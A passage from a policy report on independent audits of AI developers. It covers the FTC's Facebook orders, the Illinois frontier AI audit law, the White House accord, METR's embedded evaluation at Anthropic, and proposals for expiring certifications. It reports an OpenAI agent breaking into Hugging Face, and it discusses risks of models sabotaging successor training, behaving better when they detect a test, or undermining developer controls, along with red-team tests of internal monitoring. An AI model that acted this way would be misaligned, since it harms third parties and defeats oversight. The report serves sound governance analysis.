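Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and its compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the program follows the order, and certify overall compliance once a year. Only the independent directors' committee can remove the compliance officers. The FTC says a false certification can lead to personal civil and criminal penalties. The risk of prison gives executives a strong reason to check whether the claims are true, but the certification is still a statement by management.

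The order also requires a privacy review before Facebook launches any new or modified product. If a product poses a material risk, staff must write a fuller report on the data involved, the safeguards, and any known alternatives they rejected. Every quarter, the assessor receives these reports and a list of all review decisions at least 21 days before the directors' committee meets. The assessor can use the list to check whether staff classed a risky product as minor. These requirements are much closer to continuous assurance than anything in the quoted terms of the 2012 order, although the formal assessment still covers two years.

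### Whether the new design worked

The first assessment by the new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, covered six months and was reported in June 2021, nearly two years after the settlement. According to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, Protiviti used principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, and did not rely on management's assertions. It found that Facebook had laid the foundations for a better program but that gaps and weaknesses remained. Facebook acknowledged that it had to make more progress.

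Protiviti's findings are some evidence that the redesign worked, since PwC had reached a favorable overall conclusion three times. But Protiviti was also examining a new program after a huge fine, when a clean report would have been hard to believe, so its findings may reflect the circumstances as much as the rules. Protti (2021), a senior Facebook executive who ran the privacy program, gives the company's view in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the settlement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of how it protects privacy.

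Outsiders have little means of checking the assessments. The news service MLex asked for the report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the FTC approved extensive redactions that Facebook had requested. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, concluded that the released parts suggested compliance with some of the order's terms, but that overall compliance was impossible to judge.

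The FTC later wanted stronger terms. Law360's *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc* (2019), a case page with later updates, reports that in January 2024 a federal judge refused to stop the agency from revising the settlement while Facebook's parent company, Meta, appealed. The attempt to revise the settlement suggests the agency was dissatisfied, but it doesn't show whether the assessments had failed or had uncovered problems that called for new rules.

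### Lessons for companies that write their own rules

A company that releases products quickly has good reasons to change its controls often, but this also gives it many chances to drop the ones it fails. An auditor can guard against this by listing every control the company has removed or weakened since the last report, the risk each control addressed, and whatever addresses that risk now. If an AI developer's safety framework supplies the audit criteria, the list would also have to include changes to the framework.

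The auditor should also work backward from known failures. Gray suggests that assessors consider credible complaints from outside groups. An auditor could collect these complaints, the company's incident records and press reports, then ask which control should have prevented each problem. If no such control exists, the auditor should report the gap, even if every existing control passed its tests. This might have exposed the weakness in Facebook's treatment of app developers, because a developer had broken the rules and Facebook had no control to stop it in advance.

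A regulator can't rely on the biennial report to learn about recent products. The quarterly reviews under the 2019 order are much more current, but they go to Facebook's chief executive and the assessor, and the FTC gets a copy only if it asks. If a company releases products often, the regulator could require a copy every quarter.

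## Outside audits of AI developers in Illinois law and the White House accord

The FTC's orders bound only Facebook, which had accepted them to settle charges. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of every AI developer above a certain size. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden. On 29 September, six companies signed a short, voluntary accord at the White House in which they also promised to use outside auditors. Neither the law nor the accord specifies what period an audit covers or requires a new audit when a developer releases a new model.

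### Whom the Illinois law covers

The bill met little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer" needs an audit, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

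From 1 January 2028, a large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

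The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. But the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so the auditor will judge the developer largely against its own promises, as PwC did at Facebook. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives the auditor a public record of changed promises, though it may not show when staff have weakened a procedure that isn't in the framework.

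### What the auditor must conclude

The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and audits. The auditor must also explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The report must describe the audit method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

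The Illinois Act's reporting requirement is less demanding than that of ISAE 3402, under which auditors list even minor deviations. The Illinois auditor has to report only material ones, so a single late signature might not appear in the report. The Act also doesn't state whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance.

Incident reporting is outside the required audit because it is in a different section of the Act. A developer has to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but the auditor does not have to check whether the developer met that deadline. The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

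### Access and independence

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything it published in redacted form. It may require the auditor to review them on its premises and may restrict taking notes and copying or keeping documents. These limits are understandable for files on biological weapons or security weaknesses, but they would also make it harder to inspect the auditor's work afterwards. Such an inspection could have caught the kind of audit that DeepDelver alleges at Delve. The Act refers to materials and does not expressly mention interviews, live systems or access to the models.

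The Act's independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Nobody in Illinois has to approve the choice, whereas the 2019 Facebook order requires the FTC's approval. The Act also doesn't expressly stop an audit firm from selling the developer other services or from auditing the same client for decades.

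### Whether the audit covers a period or a date

The Illinois Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but gives no start or end date for the period the auditor examines. The wording suggests that an audit covers a period rather than a single day, since an auditor can hardly describe whether a company "has substantially complied", or explain its deviations, by looking at one day. The natural reading is that each audit covers the past year.

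However, a developer could argue for a shorter audit period. One audit might cover January to June 2028 and the next January to June 2029, leaving the six months in between uncovered by any report. The Act requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", but in the US that phrase normally means the accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements. SOC 2 auditors work under separate attestation standards.

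The law also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the first audit covers calendar 2028 and the auditor takes four and a half months, as METR's SOC 2 auditor did, the report would become public in mid-June 2029, almost three years after the governor signed the law. By then, a developer that released a model every two months from 1 January 2028 would have released nine models.

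A first audit covering only six months, the usual minimum under the Australian standard described earlier, could be public by September 2028 if the auditor took six weeks to report. An earlier report is possible, but the auditor would have little to test because the duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as the audit requirement.

### What a new model triggers

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Nothing else in the Act depends on a release, so the developer doesn't have to notify its auditor, wait for a review or get a new audit.

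| Event | What a large developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| New or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report | At release or before |
| Material change to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification | Within 30 days |
| Critical safety incident | Report it to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Within 72 hours |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
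| Internal use of frontier models | Send the agency summaries of any risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Each year | Retain an independent auditor | No completion date |

The developer's framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a modified model needs a new report, so the developer classifies its own changes. Cloud providers do the same under FedRAMP 20x, but the government defines the categories they use.

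The summaries of internal-use assessments may be the most current information the state gets, and they could cover a model before its release. But they come from the developer, the state keeps them confidential, and no auditor has to check them before the state receives them.

The annual audit can still improve the transparency reports. If the auditor compares each report with the underlying test results, a developer that exaggerated in March risks being exposed the following year. That risk deters exaggeration, but the audit comes too late to help anyone who relied on the March report.

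### Publication and penalties

The public will see more of these reports than of SOC 2 reports. The developer can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or public safety, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The redactions may leave little to read, as they did in Facebook's assessments. The attorney general and the emergency management agency automatically receive only the redacted copy, but the Act requires the developer to keep the full report while a model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

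The agency must review incident reports, but the Act does not require it to read the audits. Large developers pay fees that cover the cost of administering the law, so the agency could afford to hire some specialists.

The penalty for not getting an audit is at most $1 million the first time and at most $3 million each time after that. The same limits apply to missing documents, false statements about its compliance, and breaches of its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit and trivial for the largest, so bad publicity would probably matter more.

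Because a developer can be punished for breaching its framework, every material deviation an auditor reports is potential evidence against the developer. This gives the audit some force, since the attorney general doesn't have to find the breach. It also gives the developer another reason to make vague promises and to argue with the auditor about what counts as material.

### The White House accord

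The accord followed public alarm about AI systems that had broken into other companies' computers. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

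Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will have internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. An internal team will make sure the controls work. An independent "auditor or evaluator" will assess whether they are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

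The White House accord is broader than the Illinois law in one way, because its controls have to work while a model is still in training. The phrase "operating as intended" also points to operating effectiveness, which an auditor can't establish from documents alone. But the text gives no period, date or frequency for the outside assessments, and a new model triggers neither an assessment nor a public report. "Auditor or evaluator" could mean an accounting firm that tests release records or a research group such as METR, which has examined Anthropic from the inside, and the two would do very different work.

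The four commitments also don't require anyone to publish the results or send them to the government. The outside auditor reports to the company's own board. Its reports may well improve the company's decisions, but outsiders would see only what the company chose to release, as with continuous auditing in finance.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, whereas the Illinois law will cover any company that exceeds its thresholds.

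### An auditor before a standard

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
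| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies set no date for finishing an audit. They also plan to hire the auditor up to a month before they have minimum standards. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported after the meeting that the parties had not yet fully defined which "key areas" the controls must monitor (*白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*, 2026). Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor should decline an assurance engagement if the criteria are unsuitable. A firm could sign a contract in December and help clarify the criteria in January, but if it helped write them, it would later judge controls against its own rules.

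The board committees will have almost no outside evidence at their first meetings. If the standards take effect on 31 January 2027 and an auditor then tests six months of operation, the test period will end in late July. A committee that meets in January can check whether the company has hired people and written rules, but it can't yet know whether staff follow them.

### Who may audit

Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state every year but has no register of auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer is the first to judge whether a firm meets this requirement, when it chooses its auditor.

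Legislators in other states have started with rules about auditors. California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. An early version of the state's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits. Virginia's HB 797 also deals with who may verify AI systems. None of these bills had created an audit duty like Illinois's by July 2026, when Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) called that requirement a first.

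Enrollment would be most useful for removing bad auditors. It would not show that the remaining auditors were good, since all of Delve's customers could have used enrolled firms.

A federal law might eventually replace the Illinois audit. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte whose text is dated 22 July, would create federal oversight of frontier AI, and its full title includes "Independent Evaluation". It had not become law by the end of September, when Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

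If Congress passed such a law, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal rules instead, provided those rules required audits and incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to its own. The accord's four commitments don't include incident reporting, so it seems unable to serve as a substitute.

### Whether the mandate came too early

One objection is that governments are requiring audits before anyone has settled what an AI audit is. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, the think tank Institute for Security and Technology argues that requirements such as third-party audits depend on unstated prerequisites. The same criticism applies to the Illinois law. A developer could hire a friendly firm with a weak method, and both could plausibly claim to have complied.

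The reply is that nobody will build an auditing profession without customers. The history of continuous auditing supports this view, because most companies bought only the outside opinions that they were legally required to buy. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half to develop the expertise the Illinois law requires.

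Firms that sell audits benefit from a mandate, which brings them clients, and from a strict standard, which keeps out cheaper competitors. Law firms benefit from any new law that companies need explained. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), for example, presents the Act as part of a broader move from disclosure to verification. That description is fair, but it also serves the firm's commercial interest.

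The reply is persuasive about demand but weaker about quality. SOC 2 had strong demand, detailed criteria and a licensed profession, yet the AICPA still had to warn reviewers about firms that issue identical reports. An AI auditor in Illinois need not be an accountant, so the profession's independence rules and peer reviews may not apply. If the first firms to win clients are the cheapest and least demanding, their methods could become the "best practices" that the Act requires later auditors to follow.

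Illinois could reduce that risk before 2028 without delaying the audits. The legislature could specify the period each audit covers, require each period to start when the previous one ends, and set a deadline for the audit report. None of these changes depends on a mature science of AI evaluation. Under the Act, the emergency management agency is to recommend amendments, but its first report is not due until 1 January 2029, when an audit period covering calendar 2028 would have only just ended. Proposals for accrediting auditors and grading the depth of their work could fill more of the gaps, but neither the Act nor the accord adopts any of them.

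## Evaluators working inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, ahead of the accord's deadlines, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access close to that of its own employees. People who work this way are called embedded evaluators. They might avoid the problem of stale reports because they can see a model during training. Two assessments of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November give some idea of how quickly such work can reach the public and how much of the evidence is published with it.

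### The terms

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own understanding. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

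Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

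Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its research assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. SOC 2 auditors and FedRAMP assessors, by contrast, depend on their clients' fees.

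The other evaluators are SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has more to lose than METR if a damning report deters buyers. Anthropic admits that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

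OpenAI allows less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November give each one only the access a particular project needs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the pledge. METR, for example, can set its own priorities in an alignment assessment, but only within one large training run. Apollo Research, another of the four, studies whether models deceive their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

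### What METR found

METR set out to measure how much faster Anthropic improves its models now that AI does some of the research. About two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the consultant Brinsa says METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

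Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR found that these scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, and it was 1.4 when other developers' models were included.

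In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Benchmarks alone could hardly support a figure as definite as two, so the estimate depends heavily on other evidence. The public can't see most of that evidence, because the evaluators say Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

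The other publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns a report Anthropic issued in August on the dangers of its models. METR read a private version of that report along with other internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

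Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure) and was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true value was above two would be about 46%. Even if the estimate leaned high, Anthropic's public statement that the speedup had "not yet" reached two was too confident.

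An auditor who only checks that a procedure took place could not make this kind of finding. Anthropic assessed its models against the threshold and published a conclusion, so an auditor testing that control would have found no exception. METR examined the measurements behind that conclusion and came to a different view.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. A new threshold may well be clearer or stricter than the old one, but Facebook's replacement of a control on phone makers is a reason to have an outsider compare the two each time a threshold changes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has since gone further than the review, saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

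### Sixteen weeks from the models to the review

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the dates of Anthropic's report, and METR's publications supply the rest.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Last day covered by Anthropic's risk report | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| 1 September | METR publishes its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 48 |
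| 22 September | METR publishes its evaluation of another, Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 |
| 20 October | METR reviews the report's section on misalignment | 97 |
| 5 November | METR reviews the section on automated research | 113 |

Anthropic took 30 days to publish its report, and METR took another 83 days to publish the later review. The total of 113 days is a little shorter than the four and a half months that METR's SOC 2 auditor needed. By the time outsiders could read a second opinion on whether the July models had crossed a threshold, Anthropic had released at least two newer models.

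METR had examined both of those models before release, but its check of the first, Mythos 5.1, was limited. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview, and ran a few tests itself during 10 business days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. The public therefore got a prompt check that depended heavily on the developer, and a more thorough one months later, when the models it covered were no longer the newest.

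The review of 20 October was also light. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Older terms let Anthropic block publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

The research assessment was much more current because METR published it a week after finishing work on 29 October. If METR repeated that schedule without a break, and each 11 weeks of work counted as an audit period followed by one week of reporting, the earlier formula gives a longest wait of 12 weeks and an average of 6.5. That would be faster than any audit schedule in the first section's table, but the assessment covered only one question, and assessing a full safety framework would involve dozens.

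### What standing access lacks, and what it adds

Unlike a SOC 2 audit, METR's arrangement with Anthropic has no fixed period, no complete list of controls tested and no formal opinion. The evaluators can investigate whatever seems most worrying at the time, which makes sense when the risks change quickly.

The drawback is that readers can't tell why an evaluator hasn't reported on a topic. If METR publishes nothing about the security of model weights for a year, it may have looked and found nothing, or it may have spent the year on something else. A SOC 2 report would show whether the auditor tested those controls, and how.

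One of Anthropic's own lapses shows why a dull list of where its models are used can matter. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, the August report disclosed that these classifiers were off for 133 million chats with contractors, over about eleven months. An auditor with a full list of the places where people used the models, who checked each for a working classifier, should have found this on the first pass. An embedded evaluator might never have thought to check, because whether a classifier is on is a less interesting question than how well it works.

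METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger of AI agents acting on their own inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March, so readers know which weeks it describes. But it came out in May, so even with a one-month window, its findings were about two months old when published.

The main advantage of standing access is that it covers internal use. For its research assessment, METR received the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, including models never released to the public. The August report covers one of these, Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. A rule triggered by public release, such as the Illinois requirement for a transparency report, would not apply to Model 2, even if the model did much of Anthropic's research.

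Evaluators could have some of the benefits of both methods. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in proposing that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months on four such claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. Apollo will also publish the questions it could not assess. Readers could then tell untested claims from confirmed ones, which is the main benefit of the list in a SOC 2 report.

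### The Hugging Face incident

The best argument for letting evaluators in early comes from a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about having it become one of Anthropic's evaluators.) Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

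Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, lets its staff use an early version in April, and gives outside evaluators the final version for ten days in June. If an agent running on the early version attacks another company in April, the evaluators' tests come two months too late, no matter how good they are.

Apollo gives three more general reasons. First, a model can do serious harm during internal use, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff run the model, and an evaluator can't learn about those procedures from the model alone. Third, a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. This is less of a problem with records of ordinary internal work, although a model that suspects it is always being watched could behave well there too.

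This argument is convincing about the limits of late testing, but it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own staff had full access and did not prevent it, and six visitors could read only a tiny share of the logs from thousands of agents. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument.

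Evaluators are more likely to help by testing the company's defenses than by spotting one bad agent among thousands. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported similar results at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had worked for three weeks. These exercises resemble an auditor's reperformance of a control, and the time between releases is often long enough for one or two people to complete one.

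### Friday drinks

The access that makes embedded evaluators useful could also make them reluctant to criticize. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday and enjoy themselves, until they are almost friends with the people they are judging. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of technology law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

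METR had close ties to the AI industry before its staff worked inside Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

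So far METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its November review, it challenged the company on an important threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged the evidence in the previous risk report inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", though METR still agreed with the report's conclusion on the basis of other evidence. But these examples are weak evidence about whether METR will be captured, because capture takes time and the May review came before the new arrangement. A better test will be whether METR is as blunt after its staff have worked inside Anthropic for two years.

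Anthropic's main safeguards are financial independence and the right to publish, but neither does much to keep friendships with Anthropic staff from biasing evaluators. METR could rotate its staff and have colleagues who never visit Anthropic review each draft. A second evaluator would also help if both examined the same thing, because each would know that the other might report what it left out. That pressure is weak if SecureBio handles biology and METR handles automated research.

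Gyges's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, and the government backs them if the bank ignores what they find. METR can only publish its findings, and an evaluator who wants access again next year has a reason to be tactful.

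### Who can check the redacted evidence

Chiodo thinks a developer that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei replies that Anthropic may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Edwards remains wary and expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

The November assessment partly supports both sides. Anthropic let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion, and METR used its right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, which is more than readers of the FTC's version of the 2013 Facebook assessment knew. But most of the best evidence was left out, and METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

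The redaction rights for that assessment also covered any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. METR had started the work two months before the announcement, so it may have been working under earlier terms. If so, the new rules have not yet been tested on an assessment this demanding. Even under those rules, Anthropic could redact a good deal by interpreting a category like model architecture broadly.

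Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Both safety and profit are reasons to withhold such information, since details of how to speed up AI research could make an already fast race faster and are also what a company would hide from its competitors. An outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction, which also makes METR's opinion of it hard to check.

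A committee of the British Parliament tried to see the redacted material, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, even to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

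A government body that already handles secrets could read the full evidence and state whether it supports METR's conclusions, without revealing any of the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, would be an obvious candidate. The 2019 Facebook order goes further by letting the FTC demand the assessor's own files. Anthropic could agree to the same rule for METR's files now, but only a law or an order would stop it from withdrawing later.

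## Proposals for AI assurance that expires or is renewed

METR's reviews of Anthropic have no expiry date. Someone who reads one in the spring of 2027 will have to guess whether its conclusions still hold for the models Anthropic is running by then. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state, with each finding, what would make it out of date.

### Matching reviews to the pace of change

The proposal bases the timing of audits on how fast different parts of a company change. Governance, safety culture, security and the procedures for releases and incidents change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth every six or twelve months. A training run, a release, further training of an existing model or a serious incident would each trigger a separate review of whether the controls worked and the decision was sound. Software would continuously check whatever can change within hours, such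 as the model's behavior through the API, its settings and how people use it. A lead auditor would combine the results.

A release procedure needs two of these schedules. The auditor would examine its design once or twice a year and its use each time a model is released. A review triggered by the release could have found, within days, the late signature listed in the invented exception table.

The continuous checks are necessary because a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. The developer might give it a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. An auditor who recorded only the model's version number would miss these changes.

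### One finding through a model update

Under live certification, the auditor keeps a current record of the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the ways people can reach the model. When one of these conditions changes materially, the auditor flags or downgrades the finding until someone has reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organization has to apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

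In a hypothetical example, an auditor tests a developer's safeguards with 300 requests for help with biological weapons, drawn at random from a private collection, and none succeeds. By the formula used earlier for SOC 2 samples, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such requests is 1.0%. The auditor states that this finding applies only while the model is version 4.0, the classifier and its settings are unchanged, and the model has no access to software for designing proteins.

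| Date in 2027 | Event | Status of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The auditor publishes the finding | In force |
| 20 February | The developer fixes a billing error | In force, because no condition has changed |
| 8 March | The developer tells the auditor that version 4.1 is coming | In force, with a notice of the coming change |
| 22 March | Version 4.1 replaces version 4.0 | Flagged as untested on the current model |
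| 24 March | The auditor has tried 60 of the requests, and none has succeeded | Downgraded, with an upper bound of 4.9% |
| 5 April | The auditor has tried all 300, and two have succeeded | Renewed, with an upper bound of 2.1% |

Two successes instead of none could easily be due to chance, so the auditor can't conclude that version 4.1 is easier to misuse. But customers no longer have grounds to rely on the 1.0% figure, and they learned this two weeks after the release. With only an annual report on 2027, they would not have learned it until February 2028. Both figures apply only to requests like those in the auditor's collection, and a determined attacker will think of other kinds.

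The example depends on the developer announcing the update; otherwise, the auditor needs another way to detect it. A digital fingerprint of the weights would change after any edit, however trivial. Some techniques can detect changes to the weights from the model's answers alone, but Brundage and colleagues say the limits of these techniques are poorly understood, and few people have studied whether anyone could reliably detect a change to a classifier or to the model's standing instructions.

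There is also no agreed test of which changes are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but nobody has settled, for instance, how much more capable a model must become before it needs a new certificate. FedRAMP's categories don't solve this, because they classify changes by their effect on government data.

Without such a test, reviews could overwhelm live certification. The developer in the exception table made 140 changes to its misuse classifier in a year. If every change suspended the finding for a week, the finding would hardly ever be in force. If only one in ten did, the finding would be suspended for about 98 days, or 27% of the year. Someone other than the developer should decide which changes suspend the finding.

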